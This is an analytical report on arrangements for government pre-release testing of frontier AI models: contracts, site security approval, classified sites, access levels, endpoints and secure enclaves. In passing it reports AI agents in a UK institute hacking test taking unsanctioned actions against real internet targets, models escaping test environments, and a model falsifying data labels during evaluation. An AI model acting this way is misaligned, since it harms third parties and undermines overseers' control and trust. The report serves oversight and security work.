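| Bernard and colleagues | Master agreement | 55 days | 22 days | Negotiation of terms only |
| UIDP | Master agreement | 103 days | 73 days | Probably the whole period up to signature |
| Clinical Trials Ontario, University Health Network | Template | 90 to 130 days | About 5 days | Whole negotiation before, legal review after |
| Clinical Trials Ontario, Bayer | Template | 6 to 10 weeks | 6 to 10 days | Contract timeline |
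| Clinical Trials Ontario, Bayer, one study at eight institutions | Template | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 10 days | Contract review |

In the two American comparisons, a master agreement saved 33 days and 30 days, cuts of 60 and 29 per cent respectively. The second comparison has longer totals both with and without an agreement. If those totals cover everything up to the final signature, the agreement shortened the negotiation by roughly a month and left about 50 days of other work unchanged.

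These were ordinary contracts, and companies and hospitals were not randomly assigned to use a master agreement. Parties that sign one have usually worked together before and expect to do so again, so they might have negotiated faster than strangers even without it. Some of the 33 days may therefore reflect familiarity rather than the agreement.

The Ontario figures deserve less weight because they come from organisations that chose the template and are pleased with it, and because the hospital group compares a whole negotiation with legal review alone. Still, the eight-institution study suggests that a template helps most in trials with many sites, which cannot open fully until the slowest site has signed.

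These sources give no comparable figure for the Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement, the best-known American template. According to Bernard and colleagues, lawyers from 25 research centres, working with several drug companies, spent two years agreeing on its text. By 2018 more than 300 organisations had accepted it. That is good evidence that rivals can agree on common terms, but it doesn't show whether the template saved time. Researchers were still collecting data on the effect of a related template used in publicly funded trials.

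Master agreements can be short. The one for the child psychiatry network ran to seven pages, with a two-page addendum for each new study. Most investigators accepted the wording unchanged, but some universities negotiated at length. *Improving and sustaining the site investigator community*, a set of recommendations from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, advises companies to use master agreements "whenever possible" and to prepare a template of the main administrative terms.

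### How far the comparison carries

*Activating clinical trials*, a study of how the University of South Florida starts its trials, found that contract negotiation took 54.9 days on average and budget negotiation 46.3. These add up to 101 days, but the whole administrative process averaged 76.6, so the two must have overlapped. Even if the contract had taken no time, budget negotiation would still have delayed a typical trial by more than six weeks.

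The same study found that contract negotiation took a median of 33 days, three weeks less than the average, because a minority of contracts took much longer. A standing agreement may therefore help most by preventing the occasional very long dispute. An institute with a one-week testing window would miss its chance to test the model if it had such a dispute, but it might finish an ordinary negotiation in time if it started early enough.

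Institutes have some advantages over hospitals. Five developers and two institutes make at most ten pairs, so they could sign master agreements one by one, without two years of meetings to write a text for hundreds of users. A shared template would still help with Nick Clegg's complaint about separate arrangements for every country. Tests that involve no payment also avoid the budget negotiations that took so long in Florida.

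In other ways, the comparison understates how hard it is for institutes to reach an agreement. A drug company needs hospitals in order to sell its drug, so both sides want the contract signed. An AI developer can release its model without any government test, so its lawyers have less reason to hurry. Trial contracts also rest on decades of practice, while lawyers have only a few years' experience with reduced-safeguard models and no settled view on who is responsible when a model attacks a third party during a test. A first agreement could easily take longer than 55 days, and a standing agreement would then save more time on each later model. I would not use the 33-day figure as an estimate for AI testing, but standing agreements probably save time there too.

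### Stale terms and silent testers

An obvious risk of settling terms in advance is that they become outdated as the technology changes. In August 2024 few people were thinking about models that could break out of a test environment and attack another company. An agreement from that month might give testers only a chat connection, when they now need to watch a model work for days with its own tools. A developer could then cite the contract to refuse the extra access.

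The parties could review the agreement every year, or after a serious incident or a large jump in capability, and change only the outdated clauses. The old terms should stay in force until both sides have signed new ones. If they expired first, the institute might have no agreement in the week of a launch, when its bargaining position is weakest.

Charnock and colleagues propose a procedure for evaluators to request access beyond what the agreement lists when needs arise between reviews. Developers should grant these requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should then explain. Considering each request takes up security staff's time and delays the test, but replacing the agreement for every model would be a greater burden.

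A more serious worry is that standing agreements could silence evaluators. If a developer insists on a veto over publication, a standing agreement extends that veto to every future model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that companies control the terms of outside evaluation whether they pay for it or only agree to it, and that even unpaid evaluators can face limits on what they report. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host independent evaluators, and disputes over publishing the findings had begun by November.

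Negotiating separately for each model would give the institute more chances to remove a bad clause, but only a few days before release, when the developer can stall until the model is released. The institute does better to negotiate publication rights once, early, and to refuse a standing agreement that lacks a guaranteed right to publish. AEF-1's rule on redaction is a reasonable minimum. The agreement should also let the institute say publicly that it tested a model, when, and with what access, even if security requires it to withhold everything else.

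Charnock and colleagues mention that developers could be reassured by an exit clause letting a company block publication of the findings, provided that the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. This is more accommodating than it needs to be. The clause may be reasonable for a first experiment with a nervous company, but in a standing agreement it would let the developer suppress the worst report and publish all the others, and readers would have trouble telling a blocked report from a late one.

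Even an excellent publication clause leaves testers under some pressure to soften their findings. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work about researchers who depend on the technology industry and may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. An institute that hopes to test next year's model has the same incentive under any contract, and perhaps a stronger one if it has a long, comfortable relationship with the developer. A binding duty to provide access would weaken the incentive, but the 2024 memoranda created no such duty. Requiring the institute to publish something about every test by a fixed date would help a little, because staff would then have to decide deliberately to soften a report, and colleagues could notice.

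## Approving the testing site and its systems

A contract can forbid testers to leak a model, but it can't stop a thief who gets a tester's password. Before a developer connects an unreleased model to somebody else's computers, its security staff will want to know who can use those computers, what else runs on them and what happens to the files afterwards. Government officials need the same answers before they approve the system, and most of those answers don't change from one model to the next.

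### What developers are afraid of

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the security risks of outside testing into seven categories. For the paper, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations and the security field. Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators but not government bodies, so parts of it need adapting for the UK and US institutes.

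Four of the seven risks bear directly on the site. The most obvious is theft of the model. A thief can copy the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or ask the model a huge number of questions and train an imitation on the answers. Another risk is accidental exposure. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

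Stolen credentials let an outsider pose as a tester. In the RUSI paper's example, from August 2025, attackers stole the digital keys of a sales chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to take large amounts of data. The last of the four risks is access that continues after it is needed, such as an account that still works months after the test. The paper's example, in which a contractor for Anthropic left a folder of instructions open to anyone, is weaker because it is a case of careless settings. None of these incidents happened at a government institute, and the paper warns that some of its risks are still hypothetical.

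The remaining three categories cover attempts to work out how the developer trained the model, tamper with it, or use prompts to get around its safeguards.

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access adds to each risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes only slightly or indirectly. They also use three access levels: AL1 allows only questions and answers, AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals, and AL3 gives full access to weights and documentation. These are their ratings for the four risks that concern the site. A dash means they gave no rating.

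| What testers can reach | Access level | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlives the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | AL1–AL2 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, to read | AL2–AL3 | High | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, to change | AL2–AL3 | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings, such as standing instructions | AL1–AL2 | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
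| Training data | AL2–AL3 | – | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | AL1–AL2 | – | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and software around the model | AL1–AL2 | – | – | – | High |
| Servers that run the model | AL2–AL3 | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The ratings are expert judgement, and the paper calls them indicative. The row on test data and results matters more for an institute than the paper suggests. Hurel and colleagues count it among the least risky kinds of access overall, but rate its risk of accidental exposure as high. It is also the only row that covers something an institute always keeps on its own machines. If testers send their questions over a network, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the site holds only keys, transcripts and findings. But the findings of a successful test include working methods for defeating the model's safeguards, so the site needs good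 protection even if it never holds a model.

### What they ask for in return

The RUSI paper lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. To prevent theft, it recommends screening the testers, systems that block file exports, and a duty to destroy data afterwards. To guard against stolen credentials, it recommends physical security keys, a second proof of identity at login, and a mandatory assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. It also recommends keys that expire automatically, an end date in the contract, and checks for dormant accounts.

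The paper makes the developer responsible for every technical control. That may suit a small private evaluator working through the developer's own systems, but a government institute owns the machines its testers use and will have to run many of the controls itself.

Who should carry out the security assessment is a harder question. A developer can send its own security team to inspect a start-up's office and refuse access if the team is not satisfied. A government is unlikely to let five companies each inspect its building, and could hardly do so if secret work goes on there. It will probably offer developers a summary of its own assessment, and the approval is reusable only if they accept it. If each company insists on its own list of questions, the institute's security staff will spend much of their time answering them.

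The RUSI controls also conflict with the UK institute's request that developers keep no logs of its tests. They include logging testers' sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries, so that a developer can notice someone trying to copy the model. To resolve this, the developer could count queries without storing their content, while the institute keeps the full record on its approved system and searches it if the count looks odd. Copying a model through its answers takes a very large number of them, so a count should catch the crudest attempts.

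### One approval for many models

US federal agencies already have a routine for approving computer systems. Security staff define what the system includes and decide how sensitive its information is. They choose controls suited to that sensitivity, test whether the controls work, and list the remaining weaknesses. A senior official then signs an authorisation to operate, which accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf.

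An authorisation that names one model will be out of date within months. If it named a class of models instead, a new model in that class would need no new approval. The class could be, for example, unreleased models, including reduced-safeguard versions, that stay on the developer's servers and that testers reach from a fixed set of machines. An institute that wanted to hold a model's weights itself would fall outside this class and need a second, stricter approval, since Hurel and colleagues rate read access to internals as high-risk for both theft and accidental exposure.

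Such a description should also cover what testers will let the model do, because machines that are safe enough for a model that only answers questions may be quite unsafe for one that can run programs. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) similarly points out that any future legal duty to test would have to specify whether it covers only the model or an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection.

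Authorisations can lapse, and many agencies have traditionally renewed theirs every three years, though an agency that monitors a system continuously can leave its approval open-ended. A significant change to the system, such as a new cloud supplier or network route, calls for a new review of whatever it affects, as does a serious incident. Between reviews, staff scan for weaknesses and fix them.

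FedRAMP, a US federal programme for cloud services that began in 2011, is the best-known American example of a reusable approval. Before it, a company that sold online storage to ten agencies could face ten security reviews. Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor tests the service against a common list of controls, and other agencies can reuse the results. Each agency still signs its own authorisation, but a 2022 law requires agencies to presume that the existing review is adequate. The supplier has to keep reporting on its security and get approval for significant changes. The first review sometimes takes a year or more, and the saving comes when later agencies reuse it.

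An institute can use FedRAMP directly by building its test systems on an approved cloud service, so that its own staff review only what they have added. FedRAMP fits less well as a model for dealing with developers, because it lets the government check companies, whereas in model testing the companies need assurance about the government. Congress could tell agencies to presume that a review was adequate, but no one has told AI developers to do the same, and when testing is voluntary they can ask for as many extra checks as they like. The best argument for a common review is probably that it saves developers' security staff work.

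### Classified sites

Some tests can't take place in an ordinary office because the questions are secret. A tester checking whether a model could help with a nuclear weapon must know the right answer, and writing it down may create a classified document. Another reason in the United States is that Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

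A classified site takes longer to approve partly because it involves construction. The rules cover walls, doors, alarms and soundproofing, and require visitors to leave their phones outside. Security officials normally approve the plans before construction starts and inspect the result before anyone brings in classified material. An institute that begins this work only when a developer offers it a model will not finish before the model's release.

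Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so testers inside can't send questions to the developer's usual servers. The developer has to either install a copy of the model inside the secure network or run one in a cloud that the government has approved for secret work. Both options put the model's weights somewhere new, which brings back the risk of theft that remote testing mostly avoids. Each new version has to go through the same controlled transfer, and if something breaks, only engineers with the right clearance can fix it.

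Early tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, showed that an AI model could be tested at a classified site. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that the agency's specialists had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment since April to find out whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The agency already had secure facilities and experts with clearances, which avoided the slowest part of the work. But Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet in March, so the tests don't show that a classified site could be ready for a model within a few days of its release.

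The American agreements of May 2026 include classified testing in their standing terms. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements "allow" it, while Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the models will be tested in classified environments. The difference matters because the agreements can allow classified testing at no cost, but carrying it out requires an expensive site. The US institute's published duties are to lead *unclassified* evaluations, so it presumably has to book and share other agencies' secure rooms.

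The executive order gives developers some idea of the protections they can expect. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, says the order makes government access to covered frontier models subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Covered models are those that pass the order's classified threshold for hacking ability. The requirements match the fears in the RUSI paper fairly closely, but it is hard for outsiders to tell what they mean in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the testing framework, which the White House had finished in August, was still unpublished.

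### Using secure sites that already exist

The quickest way to get a classified site is to use one that another organisation already has. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are independent organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, another Federation paper, argues for a new centre under the Commerce Department and describes such centres as combining the flexibility of private organisations with the mission of a federal agency.

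The October proposal names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the department. Those contracts restrict outside work, so the centers don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP.

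The Federation made the proposal mainly so that an independent assessor could catch mistakes. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. The Federation admits that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the facilities exist.

That is true of the buildings, but it is less clear that the whole process would be faster. A research centre would add a third party to the contract, and its computers would still need approval for this particular use. A room secure enough for missile research isn't automatically suitable for a copy of a company's most valuable product. I think the idea would save the most time if the centre supplied only the site and the staff to run it, and the government's own testers did the testing. If the centre carried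 out a separate assessment, and officials had to read its report before deciding anything, the process could easily take longer.

### Access that expires, on a site that stays

Hurel and colleagues want access to end when its purpose ends. A permanent login would be the most convenient standing arrangement, because an institute could begin testing on the morning a new model appeared, but anyone who stole the login would have the same access.

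Both aims can be met by separating approval of the site from access to a model. The site, the machines, the network route and the list of roles can stay approved from year to year, while keys to a model exist only during a test. When the developer agrees to a test, its engineers issue keys to the named testers for the versions in the per-model schedule. The keys expire on a set date, even if nobody cancels them. Staff on both sides then close the accounts, store the transcripts where the contract requires, and confirm that the developer has withdrawn any reduced-safeguard version. Between tests, the site holds no working key to any unreleased model, though old findings kept there could still be stolen.

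This adds very little delay. Approving a site means writing documents, running tests and waiting for a senior official, whereas issuing keys to known people on known machines is routine. The developer also doesn't have to trust the institute indefinitely, which may make a nervous company more willing to sign a permanent arrangement.

Expiry dates can also cause trouble, because tests can overrun, as the UK institute's work on GPT-6 Astra did. If the keys stop working on a Friday evening during a long experiment, the team may lose a weekend it can't spare. Testers who have lost access this way will ask for later expiry dates the next time, and after a few rounds the keys will last for months. They would have much less reason to ask if a named person at the developer could extend a key on the same day.

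How long a key lasts could also depend on what it gives access to. In the RUSI ratings, lingering access is a medium risk if it allows someone to ask a model questions and get answers, but a high risk if it allows them to change the model's internals or reach its servers. A developer might reasonably let an institute keep a long-lived key to public models, so that the institute's engineers can maintain their software, but insist on very short-lived keys for fine-tuning an unreleased model.

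### After the summer of 2026

The RUSI paper is mostly about people who misuse access or make mistakes with it, though it also mentions models that misbehave. Two months after the paper appeared, such models had become a pressing problem for anyone who runs a testing site.

Anthropic and Meta had reported failures of their own, besides the Hugging Face break-in. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) adds Google to the list and reports that many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of such escapes over the summer. That number is a guess, but it suggests that the known cases weren't freak accidents.

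The UK institute had an incident too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in late July that staff ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute's investigation found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic, and staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute cut off all users' access to the models later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

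The agents had internet access because the institute had deliberately given it to them, not because they broke out of the test environment. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, according to the report, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. This matters for standing approvals because the approval went out of date when the models changed, even though the walls, locks and passwords had all worked. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while the test is running.

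In October 2026 the US institute, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test such agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) says the practices are meant especially for models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards, which describes most of the models the two institutes test. The NSA (2026) calls the guidance particularly crucial for people who protect national security systems, so it is also relevant to classified sites.

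Several of the practices can serve directly as conditions for approving a site. Operators should give an agent only the access its task needs, limit its network connections to an approved list where possible, and assume that it will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They should also attack their own controls before relying on them. The guidance also recommends independent outside auditors and, according to Johnson, the involvement of senior executives in decisions to pause or restart work.

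Another recommendation is to use machines once and then discard them. At a permanent site, an intruder could plant something between tests and wait for the next set of keys to arrive. Rebuilding the test machines from a clean copy each time reduces this risk. Only the design stays the same, so an official can approve it once, and automatic checks can confirm that each new copy matches it.

Under the guidance, operators should also verify and strengthen containment before they resume work after an incident. The British case is a reason to do some of this earlier, when the institute receives a model much more capable than those the site was approved for. The institute may not know how capable a model is until it has tested it, but the developer's own results would give a first indication. The institute could then begin with its tightest settings and no internet access, and relax these restrictions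 only if the first results justify it. A short restricted run would also check that the connection works, so it needn't use up much of the testing window.

Fresh checks could follow a schedule like this one, which goes somewhat further than the October guidance:

| What has changed | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new model of about the same ability | Nothing beyond keys and versions |
| A clear jump in ability, especially at hacking | Internet access, monitoring, isolation of the test machines |
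| New tools or longer unsupervised runs | The agent's permissions, and how quickly staff can stop it |
| A new supplier or network route | The part of the system it affects |
| Weights on the site for the first time | Everything, to a higher standard |
| An incident or a near miss | Containment, before any test resumes |

The second row will cause the most argument. Developers release new models largely because they are better than the old ones, so a trigger that is too sensitive would require a fresh check for every new model and make the standing approval nearly useless. The institute could set a threshold score on its own hacking tests in advance and treat any model that exceeds it as a jump in capability. Even then, the fresh check needs to cover only the controls that a more capable model might defeat, and not, for example, the door alarms or the rules for destroying old transcripts.

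## Connecting testers to each new model

Once the terms are signed and the site is approved, engineers have to connect the testers to the model. A customer can connect to a public AI model in minutes by creating an account, copying a key into a program and sending questions. Connecting to an unreleased model is a small project because the model has no public address, its settings may still be changing, and testers want versions of it that customers will never see. Engineers have to repeat part of this work for every model.

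### From an account to a trial run

The developer's engineers first set up an endpoint, the network address to which the testers' software sends its questions. They load the model onto servers, restrict the address to the institute's approved machines and issue keys to the testers named in the per-model schedule. They probably also have to exempt these accounts from the company's ordinary misuse checks, which might quickly shut down a normal customer's account for sending several hundred questions about nerve agents.

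Someone then has to decide which version the testers get. In the last weeks of development, the company saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training, and it may release a later one than the testers saw. With a precise version label, both sides know what the results apply to. The label should also include the settings, because the standing instructions and the amount of reasoning can change a model's behaviour as much as some retraining does.

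Reducing a model's safeguards for testing involves both its filters and its trained refusals. Filters are separate programs that read the questions and answers, and an engineer can switch them off. But a model trained to refuse will still do so with every filter off. To avoid those refusals, testers need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained without them and has to run on separate servers. If the developer hasn't already made one, it can't produce one on short notice by changing a setting.

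Rate limits cap how much an account can send in a given time. A limit that is high enough for a customer can be too low for a tester, because some bad behaviour is rare. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester restricted to 100 runs would have about a 16 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour, and one with 1,000 runs about 82 per cent. Apollo had three days, and its 30,000 runs of the task would have taken almost three weeks at one a minute. Brundage and colleagues count permissive rate limits as part of the minimum access an outside auditor needs. Granting them uses the developer's computing power in the weeks before a launch, when it has least to spare.

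The contract may promise that the developer won't keep the testers' questions, but an engineer still has to turn off logging. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models.

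Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's written reasoning. Testers want the full text because it can show whether a model failed at a task or declined to try. Some developers have offered a few fixed examples of the reasoning instead of the full text for every answer. Examples may help a tester understand the model, but a scoring program that checks each run for signs of deception needs the reasoning from every run.

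The testers then adapt their own software to the endpoint. The software has to put questions in the format the model accepts, carry out any action specified in the model's output, such as running a program, and pass the answer to a scorer.

A trial run checks the setup with expendable questions. Engineers can send old questions with known answers, along with a few that only a version without filters should answer. They also check that the model's reasoning is visible and that the tools work. Even small errors are worth finding. In an account of a joint exercise on testing AI agents, UK AISI recalls an earlier finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Ten minutes of trial questions won't catch every problem, so it makes sense to run one long test overnight as well.

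### What each access level adds

Deeper access takes more work to set up. Charnock and colleagues proposed the three access levels in January 2026 and listed what belongs to each. The levels combine access to the model with information about it. The last column here gives the extra work each level is likely to involve.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Extra setup work |
|---|---|---|---|
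| AL1 | Questions and answers, reasoning text, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform | Several versions to load, label and keep running |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the testers' data, control over how the model picks its words, word probabilities, the filters' verdicts | Details of the developer's own test methods, and of the model's tools and settings | A training service, storage for each altered copy, new fields for the test software to read |
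| AL3 | All of AL2, plus the model's internal signals, more flexible fine-tuning, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, the data used for safety training | Special tools that reach inside the model, perhaps at the developer's own offices |

AL1 therefore gives testers much more than chat access. Charnock and colleagues consider it suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors.

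AL2 can both save testers time and add work. Word probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, so testers can estimate its behaviour from fewer runs. This may partly compensate if a developer can't raise a rate limit or lengthen the testing window. But someone could also use the probabilities to work out the model's size and design. Fine-tuning takes more work because someone has to host each altered copy and delete it afterwards.

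In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried AL3-level model access on a closed model. Trask and colleagues say some evaluators do get direct access to weights, but most of them work as the developer's employees. Testers can study a model's internals through a controlled interface, so the weights needn't leave the developer's servers. But the tools for reading those internals depend on the model's design, and a redesigned model may need new ones. An institute can probably reuse less from one model to the next at AL3 than at the other two levels.

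The names of the access levels can mislead because papers define them differently. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as "black-box" access, meaning that testers see only inputs and outputs, and they include the reasoning text. Brundage and colleagues class the same text as "grey-box" and put helpful-only versions and custom fine-tuning in a separate category. Two engineers acting in good faith could therefore enable different things under a contract that promised black-box access, so the per-model schedule should list the specific items to enable.

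### Faults that appear after access begins

A connection that passes its trial can still fail later. In the appendix to their paper, Brundage and colleagues list practical faults that outside evaluators encounter, several of them related to capacity. They call some rate limits "crushingly low". Very large, slow models also cause errors, such as a server timing out while waiting for an answer. Other bugs in the developer's interface appear only after a test has been running for hours.

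Changes to the model do more damage. A developer may add a new reasoning setting without warning, which breaks software that relied on the old behaviour. It may also update the model halfway through the tests, which invalidates the earlier results. An overloaded provider may quietly substitute a weaker model, or a quantized one, which stores its numbers less precisely to reduce running costs. Evaluators have few ways to detect these changes.

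Brundage and colleagues cite no source for the list and don't say how common each fault is. The appendix draws partly on their own extensive experience, but it covers outside evaluators in general, many of whom use the same public services as everyone else. A government institute with a private endpoint is less likely to receive a substitute when demand from customers surges, but it has no special protection against bugs or late updates.

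These faults use up testing time because most appear only when the real model is under real load, after access has formally begun. Suppose a five-day window opens on a Monday. The testers start a long run that evening and find on Tuesday morning that the answers stopped at 2 a.m. They spend half a day ruling out their own software as the cause. The developer's engineers, who are also preparing a launch, fix the fault on Wednesday, and the testers restart the run that night. The institute formally has five days of access but can use only about three. If the developer then updates the model on Thursday, the testers must either start again or report on a version that has been replaced.

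A developer can prevent the last problem by freezing one version throughout the testing window. The two sides can also agree to start the window at the first usable run rather than the day the accounts open, and to add back any days lost to faults on the developer's side. These adjustments help only if the release date can move or the testers started early enough.

Testers can look for hidden changes to a model by sending it the same questions every morning and comparing the answers. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint". Models often answer the same question in different words, so a reliable comparison takes many repetitions. Testers who have access to the model's word probabilities should be able to detect a change sooner.

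### What can stand ready between tests

A reserved endpoint would help most. The developer could keep the address in place all year, connected to a public model or to nothing, and its engineers would point it at each new model when that model arrived.

Standing access wouldn't suit every test. Some researchers want to test whether a company notices when a criminal splits a harmful job across several accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would defeat the purpose of such a test, so an institute also needs some accounts that the developer treats like any other customer's.

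The best-documented piece of permanent equipment is Inspect, test software that the UK's AI Security Institute made freely available in May 2024. A test written in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a method for working through them, and a scorer. The method can be a single question, a long conversation, or an agent with tools. The scorer can be another AI model that marks open-ended answers against an expert's rubric. The model under test is a separate setting, so the same test can run on a new model once Inspect can connect to its endpoint. Because the software is public, a developer can check that its new model works with Inspect before any tester has access to the model.

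The AI Security Institute also periodically reruns its automated tests on models that are already public, according to its early-lessons paper. It does this to get a baseline for new results, but the reruns also keep the software in use between pre-deployment tests.

Stored test environments are harder to keep ready. Many hacking tests ask an agent to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer, and engineers can save the whole simulated network and start a clean copy in minutes. But a stored environment can become unsafe as models improve. The UK institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after its agents attacked real targets in July 2026. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that staff had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests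 and their environments. By then, about nine weeks after the incident, the institute could resume most of its testing, but more work remained. If a developer had offered a model for the riskiest tests in August, the institute would have had no suitable environment to run them in, even with a signed contract and trained staff.

The developer needs to reserve servers to run the model, and the institute needs to reserve its own for the simulated networks and any AI scorers. Idle machines are expensive, so booking capacity for launch weeks may be more realistic than reserving it permanently. Brundage and colleagues ask for enough capacity to repeat tests, which is easy to forget when budgeting.

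Naming a contact on each side takes little effort. The developer's contact must be able to get a server restarted at night or find out why a filter is still on, and the institute's must be able to say which failed test matters most. The UK institute requests technical discussions with a company's evaluators, but these cover what the model can do and how to get the best out of it, so testers still need someone to call when the connection fails.

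The public record is much fuller for the UK institute than for its American counterpart:

| Arrangement | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved endpoint | Has connected to several developers' unreleased models; unclear whether any connection stays open between tests | Same |
| Test software | Inspect | Unclear |
| Stored test environments | Yes, revised in autumn 2026 | Unclear |
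| Reserved computing power | Unclear | Unclear |
| Named contacts | Regular technical talks are a stated requirement; unclear who is on call | Unclear |
| Secure enclaves | Small pilot in 2024 | Its parent agency, NIST, has a research partnership |

The US institute could hardly have completed more than 40 evaluations without some permanent software and regular contacts. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their safeguards to test, with details of the design and known weaknesses, so the US institute's access has gone well beyond a chat window. But the White House had not yet published its testing framework when CBS News reported on it in September, so outsiders couldn't tell what it required of the connection.

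NIST also has a newer programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It might eventually supply ready-made tests for unreleased models, but its connection with the US institute's work is uncertain.

### Secure enclaves

A private endpoint still sends the testers' questions to the developer's machines, and the testers have to trust any promise not to log them. The developer could instead give the institute a copy of the model, but few would agree. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says that training the most advanced models costs tens of millions of dollars, and that companies may restrict even their own staff's access to the weights.

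A secure enclave is meant to protect both the developer's model and the tester's questions. It is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the hash using secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, producing a signature that outsiders can check. The developer and the tester each compare the hash with the one they expect. If it matches, the developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the keys to its memory.

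The hash shows which software is running, but that software could still be designed to copy the questions out. Both sides therefore have to approve all the code first, which is awkward when the code that runs a model contains trade secrets. PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets either side black out parts of its code if an automatic check shows that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

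OpenMined tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets, the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 per cent. People spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving code.

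Those 28 minutes exclude the work done before the call, when each organisation had to prepare a group of servers and change its firewall to let the other in. The team also meant to assess how long each side took to collect its internal approvals, but gives no figure. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot didn't protect anyone's real secrets.

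*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave in two pilots. AVERI, an American research institute that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's government safety institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. A government body has already tested a company's closed model in this way, though the model was small and Google had released it the year before.

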